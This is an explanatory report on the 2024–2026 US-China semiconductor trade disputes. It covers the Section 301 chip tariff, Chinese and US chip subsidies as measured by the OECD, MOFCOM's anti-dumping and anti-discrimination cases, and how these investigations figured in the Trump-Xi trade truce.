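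USTR asked China for consultations, but China declined. USTR received 26 public comments and held a hearing in March 2025. On 23 December 2025, at the end of the one-year period the law allows, the Trump administration completed the investigation that the Biden administration had begun. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) found that China's "targeting of the semiconductor industry for dominance" was unreasonable and burdened US commerce.

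The main evidence in the notice comes from Chinese planning documents. Over 25 years, central and local governments issued more than 100 industrial plans that covered chips, with over 170 numerical targets. Their last published market share targets were 56% of international sales and 80% of sales in China. USTR argued that the Chinese state controls companies closely enough to make such plans effectively mandatory. It also argued that other countries are becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers, and cited China's export restrictions on gallium, germanium and other minerals as proof that Beijing will exploit that dependence.

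The plans are good evidence of what Chinese officials wanted, but weaker evidence of what chipmakers received or how that support affected prices. The notice refers to "massive and persistent" state financial support but does not quantify it or compare Chinese and American chip prices. USTR also reasoned that Chinese companies can gain market share only by displacing foreign ones. In a growing market, though, a foreign company can lose share while selling more chips.

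Under Section 301, USTR did not have to calculate a subsidy for each exporter or show that subsidised imports had injured American producers of the same chip, as an anti-subsidy case would require. The law also does not cap the tariff at the value of the subsidy. In these respects, the US case is closer to China's anti-discrimination investigation than to the anti-subsidy case that Chinese chipmakers wanted.

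USTR set the new tariff at 0% until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. The new tariff will be added to an existing 50% tariff from an older Section 301 case about forced technology transfer. If the new rate were 25%, the importer of a $1.00 Chinese chip would pay 75 cents in Section 301 tariffs instead of 50. USTR made the decision during a tariff truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, as Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* noted.

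The tariff will apply to 18 product codes, which include processors and memory as well as the simpler chips that prompted the investigation. The codes cover only chips, their parts, and the silicon and wafers used to make them, so a Chinese chip inside an imported washing machine would not be subject to the tariff, even though USTR had set out to investigate chips in finished goods and Raimondo had stressed how many products contain them.

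No later notice appears to have changed the 2027 date or set the rate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the government also plans a broad semiconductor tariff, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

### How China supports its chipmakers

Like the United States, China gives chip companies grants and tax relief. It also relies heavily on state investment funds and state banks, whose support is harder to measure.

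In 2014, China's government set up a national fund to invest $23 billion in the industry (TechNode, 2019). A third phase, in May 2024, added about $47.5 billion (Tom's Hardware, *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*). Local governments and state-owned companies also buy stakes in chipmakers, so several levels of government may own parts of the same factory.

As with the US government's stake in Intel, buying shares is a subsidy only if the government accepts a worse deal than a private investor would. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy, calls this below-market equity. In a presentation, OECD (2022) described it as government investment in firms whose returns are consistently below what private investors would demand. For example, if a state fund invests $1 billion in a chipmaker and consistently earns $20 million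 a year when a private investor would expect $100 million, the annual subsidy is roughly $80 million.

Support other than grants was important in China's earlier chip policy. OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* estimated that 21 large chip companies worldwide received more than $50 billion of government support between 2014 and 2018. Chinese firms received 86% of the below-market equity in that study, TechNode reported. Total support for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, exceeded 40% of its revenue. These figures are too old to describe SMIC today, but they show that counting only grants can leave out much of the support a company receives.

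Cheap loans come mostly from state banks. They issue most Chinese corporate loans at rates close to the country's one-year lending benchmark, according to the OECD's *Key trends in industrial subsidies*. A bank that charges a risky chipmaker nearly the same rate as a safe borrower gives it an advantage that does not appear in any government budget. Companies may also get land or energy below market prices, but the evidence on land is mostly anecdotal.

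Foreign companies also receive some Chinese support. The OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025) found that several American multinationals had benefited from tax concessions in China, and cited US chip companies as an example of firms that may receive support there.

### What the OECD data show

In June 2026 the OECD published its MAGIC database, which covers subsidies to 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. Governments often disclose subsidies poorly, so the OECD takes most of its figures from companies' annual reports, financial statements and prospectuses. Subsidies across all 15 industries totaled $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of revenue (OECD 2026). Over the full period, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support relative to revenue as firms based in OECD countries, depending on the region.

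Subsidies to chip companies averaged just over 2% of revenue worldwide, while Chinese chip companies received nearly 10% in 2021 and 2022. The Chinese figure covers only those two years, and the worldwide average includes Chinese companies, so the two figures don't show how much more Chinese companies usually receive than their rivals.

Company size may explain part of the difference. The OECD found that smaller firms tend to receive more support relative to revenue, perhaps because programmes have fixed budgets. Chinese chip companies have generally been smaller than the American leaders, and only one was among the world's 20 largest by revenue in 2018.

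Chip companies received more support in 2024 than in 2023, but support fell slightly as a share of revenue because their sales grew by 30%.

Grants are fairly simple to count because companies report them. Tax concessions need some judgement, and cheap loans need an estimate of what a commercial lender would have charged. The OECD calculates this in three steps:

1. It divides the interest a company paid in a year by its average debt. A company that paid $30 million on average debt of $1 billion had an interest rate of 3%.
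2. It builds a benchmark rate from a risk-free rate in the currency of the debt, an addition for the company's credit risk, and a further addition for any government guarantee. If these were 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%, the benchmark would be 5%.
3. It multiplies the gap between the two rates by the debt. Here the gap is two percentage points, so the subsidy is $20 million. If the company had sales of $500 million, that would equal 4% of revenue.

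The addition for a guarantee matters because lenders treat a company as safer if they expect the government to rescue it. Without the addition, a state-backed chipmaker's low interest rate would seem to come from sound finances.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. If the right rate in this example were 4%, the subsidy would be half as large. The OECD describes its assumptions as conservative, and it leaves out below-market equity and cheap land and energy. Leaving out equity matters especially for chips because technology companies rely less on debt than steelmakers do, and governments have often supported chipmakers by buying shares. The figure of nearly 10% for Chinese chip companies is therefore probably too low.

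The data also miss much of the recent US support, because they stop at the end of 2024. The Commerce Department announced its first final CHIPS Act award only that September, so it probably made most of its payments later. Texas Instruments' accounts suggest that only about a quarter of the CHIPS Act support it had received by mid-2026 came before 2025. The 35% tax credit began in 2026, so the data exclude it. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* found that support relative to revenue had been rising in most regions since at least 2020, and that Chinese firms still received more.

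The OECD groups companies by headquarters or main place of production, so its regional figures don't show what each government spends. It would count a US grant to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as support for a Taiwanese company, and Chinese tax relief for an American company as support for an American one. This matters less for Chinese companies, which get almost all their subsidies from China.

The OECD also estimates that subsidies account for about 22% of the global market share that growing firms gained between 2005 and 2023, and almost 60% for Chinese firms. The estimate covers all 15 industries, so the effect in chips could be larger or smaller. It still gives some support to USTR's claim that Chinese subsidies displace foreign companies, and the notice has no evidence of this kind. The subsidies did not bring significant gains in productivity or profits.

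### Why the rankings differ

A country can lead on total subsidies and come last on another measure. The figures for these three countries are hypothetical.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip support | $40 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Chip sales | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Support as a share of sales | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| Support for mature-node chips | $4 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |

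Country A spends the most on subsidies overall but, because its industry is so large, the least per dollar of sales. Country B's companies get the most support relative to their size. Country C spends the least overall, but a competitor selling washing machine controllers would worry about it most.

The best-known comparison of total subsidies from 2014 to 2023 lists $142 billion for China, $55 billion for South Korea, $47 billion for the European Union and $39 billion for the United States. The figures come from a chart by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry lobby. According to Tom's Hardware, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, used them in a March 2026 report.

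The US figure matches the CHIPS Act's manufacturing budget, so it probably counts money that companies had not yet received and leaves out the tax credit. The Chinese figure excludes the 2024 phase of the national fund, but it may overstate the subsidy if it counts the full price of shares that state funds bought.

The gap is much wider relative to market share. American companies account for just over 50% of global chip shipments and Chinese companies for 4.5%, according to the same report. China spent about $32 billion for each percentage point of its companies' market share, and the United States about $0.8 billion. Chinese support was 40 times as high by this measure, compared with 3.6 times as high in total. This calculation is crude because it compares ten years of support with a recent market share, and because some of the US money goes to foreign companies. The OECD's ratios are more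 reliable because they compare each company's subsidies with its own revenue in the same year.

Support for mature-node chips would be the most relevant measure for the Chinese complaint, but no published total for China exists. According to the OECD's *MAGIC database of industrial subsidies*, the public version of MAGIC gives results by year, industry, type of subsidy and region. It does not separate mature-node chips from more advanced ones. Much of China's spending is aimed at things other than mature-node chips. The 2024 phase of the national fund, for example, focuses on chipmaking tools, design software and AI processors.

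China probably also subsidizes mature-node chips more than the US does, because so little US grant money goes to them. If a tenth of China's $142 billion had gone to these chips, that would be $14 billion, more than four times the roughly $3.1 billion in CHIPS Act awards for current-generation and mature-node chips. Adding just the tax credit that Texas Instruments had recorded by the end of 2025, at least $2.9 billion, to the US figure would reduce the ratio to about 2.4. The one-tenth share is an assumption, so the ranking remains uncertain.

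### China's reply and the overcapacity dispute

Beijing immediately rejected the December 2025 finding. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of using tariffs to "unreasonably suppress Chinese industries" and said the action would disrupt global supply chains, according to Newswav's *US says China chip policies unfair but will delay tariffs to 2027*.

The dispute widened beyond chips in March 2026, when the United States announced investigations of 16 trading partners over excess capacity, meaning factories that can make more than buyers want. China's foreign ministry called this a pretext for "political manipulation" (China Daily, *China rejects US political manipulation under cover of 'overcapacity'*, 2026). Excess capacity is closely tied to subsidies because a company with state support can build factories or keep them running when an unsupported company would stop, and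 then export the surplus cheaply.

MOFCOM gave its fullest answer in a July 2026 position paper, *China's Position on the So-called Excess Capacity Issue*. The ministry argues that WTO agreements do not define excess capacity and that large exports do not prove it exists. It points out that the United States exports 80% of its chips, so by Washington's logic the American chip industry would have excess capacity. At the paper's launch, MOFCOM official Lin Weilong said the United States could not apply the label to any capacity above domestic demand, according to China Daily's *China's commerce ministry slams US Section 301 probe targeting overcapacity as unilateralism* (2026).

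The comparison with American chip exports is a good argument against treating exports as proof of overcapacity. It does not address the complaint about subsidies, because a company can export most of its output with or without state help.

MOFCOM also compares how much of their capacity factories use in the two countries. Large Chinese industrial companies used 74.4% of their capacity in 2025, close to the latest US manufacturing figure of 75.7%. Chinese makers of computers, communications and similar equipment averaged 76.9% over three years. None of these figures covers mature-node chips separately, and a factory may be busy only because it has cut its prices.

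The ministry says China's subsidies follow WTO rules and treat domestic and foreign companies equally. It also says China sent the WTO a notification in June 2025 covering central and local programmes across the country. The OECD gives reasons for caution about relying on official disclosures. Many governments' notifications are incomplete, and 70% of WTO members made none in 2025. Many Chinese companies have also begun to publish less, reporting a single total for government grants under "other income" instead of listing each grant.

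In its position paper, MOFCOM describes research subsidies, tax incentives and cheap loans for emerging industries as "a widely accepted international practice", and says subsidies are not a problem in themselves. American officials could quote this to defend the CHIPS Act tax credit against the Chinese chipmakers' complaint. MOFCOM could reply that it objects only to subsidies that break WTO rules, and it does criticise US electric vehicle subsidies that require companies to build the cars in North America. But a subsidy does not have to be illegal to face a countervailing duty, and a common practice can still cause injury.

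In August a reporter asked MOFCOM about a possible 7.5 per cent US tariff over excess capacity, and the ministry referred back to the paper (MOFCOM, 2026). In November USTR (2026) found that excess capacity in 14 economies burdened US commerce. China is one of the 14, and the proposals would raise duties by 15 to 20 per cent across the group, according to The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). These cases cover manufacturing in general and are separate from the chip tariff due in June 2027.

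### Can China still complain?

China's $142 billion in spending on its own chip industry would not defeat an anti-subsidy case against the CHIPS Act, though an American lawyer might cite it with some force as a political argument. MOFCOM can make its findings on subsidy, injury and cause without comparing US and Chinese subsidies. In the electrical steel dispute, the WTO panel objected to MOFCOM's evidence and reasoning, not to China's support for its own steelmakers.

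Chinese subsidies could still affect the evidence. They may have paid for some of the new Chinese factories whose effect on prices MOFCOM would have to separate out, and they could distort the evidence of injury. A Chinese chipmaker that records grants as other income may report a healthy net profit while losing money on its chips. The gross margins that the Jiangsu applicants cited avoid this problem because they exclude other income. But cheap loans may have helped the same companies survive on low margins or cut their prices in the first place.

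The OECD's figures would not prove either country's case. The OECD states that its findings do not prejudge anti-subsidy investigations or WTO disputes. Its database does not record who was eligible for each subsidy, so it cannot show that a subsidy was specific. It also measures support for whole companies, while investigators need to know how much of that support benefited a particular imported product.

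The proper American response to Chinese subsidies would be a separate case against Chinese chips, with its own evidence of injury. Suppose investigators in both countries confirmed the company-wide subsidy estimates of about 2% for Texas Instruments and 10% for a Chinese rival. China could then charge a duty of two cents on a $1.00 American chip, and the United States could charge ten cents on a $1.00 Chinese chip. Neither country would have to subtract its own subsidies from the duty it charged.

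## How the investigations figured in US-China trade talks

In September 2025, MOFCOM opened both of its chip cases the day after the US government restricted 23 Chinese companies and institutions, and the day before trade talks began in Madrid. The timing was probably tactical. Seven weeks later, the White House listed an end to Chinese chip investigations among the gains of a trade truce. The January 2025 statement was closer to a warning, since China never followed it with a subsidy case that it could give up in negotiations.

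| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | US | Opens a Section 301 investigation of Chinese mature-node chips |
| 13 January 2025 | US | Announces new limits on exports of AI chips |
| 16 January 2025 | China | Says it will investigate complaints about subsidised US chips |
| April 2025 | China | Restricts exports of some rare earths and bars 11 US entities from trade with China |
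| 12 September 2025 | US | Restricts exports to 23 Chinese entities |
| 13 September 2025 | China | Opens anti-dumping and anti-discrimination cases on chips |
| 14–15 September 2025 | Both | Hold talks in Madrid |
| 29 September 2025 | US | Extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted ones |
| 9 October 2025 | China | Announces much wider controls on rare earths |
| 30 October 2025 | Both | Trump and Xi agree on a truce in Busan, South Korea |
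| 27 March 2026 | China | Opens two trade barrier investigations |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Both | Extend the truce to 10 January 2027 around Xi's visit to Washington |
| 16 November 2026 | US | Restricts remote access to advanced chips |
| 17 November 2026 | China | Threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November 2026 | Both | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### From the January statement to Madrid

The rule of 13 January 2025 would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. On 15 January the Biden administration told chip factories to check more carefully whom they were making advanced processors for. MOFCOM issued its statement on 16 January, but neither US rule had much to do with cheap mature-node chips. The Section 301 investigation from December 2024 is more closely related, because in it the US accused Chinese companies of underselling the same kind of chip. If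 the MOFCOM statement was retaliation, it was probably a response to that investigation.

China did not open a subsidy case in April 2025, when it and the United States were raising tariffs on each other, even though MOFCOM can open one without an application if it has enough evidence. This suggests that Beijing did not want such a case mainly to put pressure on Washington. It instead put 11 US entities on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). It also began to require licences for exports of several rare earths. This led to shortages that threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), whereas a duty on analog chips could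 not have done so.

Thirteen of the 23 entities that Washington restricted on 12 September were chip companies. Two of them had bought equipment for SMIC, according to a Reuters report cited by Geopolitechs (2025). A MOFCOM spokesperson asked, "Why is the U.S. imposing sanctions on Chinese companies at this moment?" The ministry announced its own two cases the same day.

The ministry had held the anti-dumping application since July, so the American restrictions could have affected only when it announced that case. The anti-discrimination case has no known applicant, so the ministry had more freedom to choose when to open it.

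The Madrid talks produced a framework agreement on TikTok's US business, according to *米中協議の概要(8月中旬~9月中旬、マドリッド会合)* (2025), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre. If China hoped the chip investigations would discourage new export controls, they soon failed to do so. On 29 September the US announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by restricted companies.

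### How analog chips became tied to AI processors

The connection between AI processors and analog chips such as gate drivers is political, since one cannot replace the other. China wants more American AI processors than Washington will sell it, so threatening to tax them would mostly hurt Chinese AI companies. China also buys large numbers of American analog chips, but Chinese companies can make many of these. Geopolitechs cites Chinese industry media as saying that Texas Instruments sold about 16.5 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) of analog chips in China in 2024, 8.4% of the market. Beijing can therefore put pressure on an American chip company in a market where China has alternatives.

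MOFCOM itself linked the dumping case to US restrictions on Chinese AI, which it cited at the start of its explanation. The anti-discrimination case goes further by directly challenging the export controls. A spokesperson described American practices as "containment and suppression" of China's advanced computing chips and AI, according to Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025).

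By then the two governments were already bargaining over the H20, an AI processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. After talks in London in June 2025, Washington gradually eased some restrictions, and in mid-July it said it would license H20 exports, according to CISTEC. The press reported in August that the US government wanted 15% of the revenue in return. Chinese officials, meanwhile, warned of security problems with the chip and told companies to avoid it.

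Geopolitechs argues that a finding of discrimination would give Beijing a clear legal basis for restricting imports of American chips, including the H20. The threat of restrictions would be more credible if Huawei could supply enough processors for Chinese AI companies to do without Nvidia's.

### What the truce said about the investigations

One of the four main Chinese commitments listed in the White House's November 2025 fact sheet is to end "retaliation" against US chipmakers and other large American companies. The fact sheet also says China will "terminate" its antitrust, anti-monopoly and anti-dumping investigations of American companies that make or supply chips. The first two terms mean the same thing, which suggests hasty drafting. China's market regulator, not MOFCOM, handles antitrust cases, and it had been investigating Nvidia and Qualcomm.

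The anti-dumping case on analog chips clearly falls within this wording. The fact sheet does not mention the anti-discrimination case or any anti-subsidy cases, presumably because there were no anti-subsidy cases to end. China was to "terminate" the chip investigations, though the fact sheet gives no date, but only "suspend" its October rare-earth controls.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed this promise. Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025) reports that, under the truce officials prepared at the talks, the United States would cancel a 10% tariff connected to fentanyl and suspend another 24% for a further year, while China would adjust its own countermeasures. MOFCOM's list also includes a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The list does not mention any chip investigation, but it includes an understanding on how to handle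 cases involving individual companies, which is vague enough to cover chip investigations.

China carried out its other promises publicly. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), for example, suspended six export-control notices until 10 November 2026. A weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities listed further steps that month, though none of its headlines concerned the chip cases. The steps included suspending special port fees on American ships and resuming imports of American logs, soybeans and optical fibre.

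Washington may have overstated what China agreed to, or Beijing may have privately agreed to stop work on the dumping case without announcing that it had traded away a Chinese industry's complaint. The second explanation is more likely, because MOFCOM is not known to have taken any step in the case since the questionnaire deadline in November 2025. MOFCOM could also have ended the case formally, since China's anti-dumping regulations allow termination if the applicant withdraws or the ministry considers it unsuitable to continue.

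### Which commitments came up for renewal

Most of the truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal" and complained that China was buying too few American farm products other than soybeans. The account of his remarks does not mention the chip investigations, which is weak evidence that they were no longer a problem in the talks.

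Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official summary of Xi's visit, confirmed that the two presidents had endorsed the extension. They also backed a new Board of Trade and reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. None of the eight points mentions export controls or trade cases.

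Beijing then renewed its commitments one at a time. It extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on US goods but kept a separate 10% tariff in force (DIGITIMES, *China extends 24% US tariff suspension*, 2026). It also extended its suspension of new rare earth export controls until January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026) and continued to suspend a ban on exports of several other materials (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

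| Chinese commitment | Original end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a 24% tariff on US goods | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspend the October 2025 export controls | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspend measures against US entities on the unreliable entity list | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspend the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
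| Keep tariff exemptions for some US goods | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Terminate investigations of US chip companies (US account only) | None | Nothing to renew |

China's chip promise did not need renewal because an investigation only has to be terminated once. Its absence from the November notices therefore does not show whether China had kept or abandoned it.

### The dispute over remote access

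A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia processor can use one over the internet by renting time on it in a Malaysian data centre. The US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, except for qualifying customers with American headquarters.

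BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the trade talks with China. His dual role makes it hard to argue that Washington keeps chip controls entirely separate from the talks, but it does not prove that the rule was meant as leverage.

China objected the next day. A MOFCOM spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but did not name any. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry said the rule went against understandings between the two sides. The published truce terms do not support a strict version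 of that claim, because Washington promised to suspend the Affiliates Rule but not to refrain from all new chip controls.

China is not known to have acted on the threat by early December. A week after making it, MOFCOM extended the suspension of the gallium ban, which suggests it wanted to preserve the truce. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate right up to the January deadline. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

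A new investigation is one plausible countermeasure. In August 2026, after the US restricted Chinese telecoms, drones and other technology, China announced a package of measures that included a national security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called the package a response to the US restrictions.

The ministry can also draw on existing cases. The anti-discrimination investigation already covers export controls, so it fits the remote-access dispute better than the dumping case does. The two trade barrier investigations are due to finish on 27 December, two weeks before the truce expires. AsiaOne describes them as counter-probes to American investigations of forced labour and excess industrial capacity. Reviving the analog case would be harder. Even if MOFCOM quietly extended it, the last possible deadline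 is 13 March 2027. If it did not, Chinese chipmakers would need to apply again while Texas Instruments is raising prices.

### Who would pay for a duty

Chinese importers would pay an anti-dumping duty to customs, but American suppliers might absorb some or all of the cost by cutting their prices. With a 20% duty, a $1.00 American chip would cost the buyer $1.20. If the supplier cut its price to about $0.83, the duty would be about $0.17 and the buyer would still pay $1.00.

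The supplier has more reason to absorb the duty when the buyer can easily switch to a Chinese chip. A carmaker that has spent months testing an American part cannot switch quickly, so it would probably pay more at first. But if the supplier absorbs the duty by cutting its export price, it widens the gap with its home price, and China could calculate a higher dumping margin when it next reviews the duty.

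The direct cost of a 20% duty would be modest. China imported about 2.54 billion yuan of the chips in question from the United States in 2024, according to the applicants' figures and estimates based on them. At the same prices and volumes, the duty would raise about 510 million yuan ($70 million) a year. It would add less than 10 yuan to the cost of a hypothetical car containing 30 of these chips. A 300% duty would raise much less than 15 times as much, because many buyers would stop importing the chips. American companies would then lose sales, and Chinese buyers would have to test replacements and might pay more for them.

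Chinese chipmakers would gain orders and could raise their prices. They would lose the most if Beijing gave up the case in a trade deal. The benefits of that deal, such as lower American tariffs or fewer restrictions on technology, would go mainly to other Chinese companies.

### Complaint or retaliation?

There is good evidence that the dumping case began with a real complaint. The Jiangsu association applied seven weeks before Washington restricted the 23 Chinese entities, and prices had fallen sharply. Geopolitechs reports that the price of one type of gate driver fell from about 6 yuan per channel in 2022 to just over 1 yuan in 2025, though it attributes the fall to intense competition in general. MOFCOM also kept the case narrow and opened it within the legal time limit.

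The ministry sent out its questionnaires on 22 October 2025, days before the Kuala Lumpur talks, but normal procedure explains the timing. Its September notice said that it would normally send them within ten working days of the registration deadline. That deadline was 3 October, during China's National Day holiday, so the questionnaires went out almost exactly on schedule.

The strongest evidence of retaliation is the announcement. China's commerce ministry published the case alongside another aimed at US policy, and complained about export controls before it mentioned prices. An official at CCPIT, China's trade promotion body, told Geopolitechs that the ministry was "pioneering the use of new investigative tools". The White House's use of the word "retaliation" is weaker evidence, because the White House had an interest in presenting the end of the cases as a concession it had won.

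The dates alone prove little, because the two governments took so many steps in autumn 2025 that almost any announcement would have come close to an American restriction or a round of talks. The apparent halt after the truce is stronger evidence that the investigations were tied to the talks. The truce did not change the prices that Chinese chipmakers had complained about, so if MOFCOM stopped work because of it, the ministry put diplomacy ahead of the complaint.

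Both readings can be true because the chipmakers decided to complain, while MOFCOM chose when to announce the case and how quickly to pursue it. Washington handled its own chip case similarly. USTR had a legal deadline of December 2025 for its finding against China, but it set the resulting tariff at zero until June 2027. Bloomberg saw the delay as an attempt to strengthen the truce, according to 华尔街见闻's *The United States has ended the previous government's investigation into chip trade* (2025).

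The anti-discrimination case is easier to explain as leverage, since it has no known applicant and targets the US government. But there is little sign that either chip case won China much. China's October rare-earth controls threatened far more American production than a duty on interface chips and gate drivers could have, and they probably created most of the pressure on Washington to agree to the truce.
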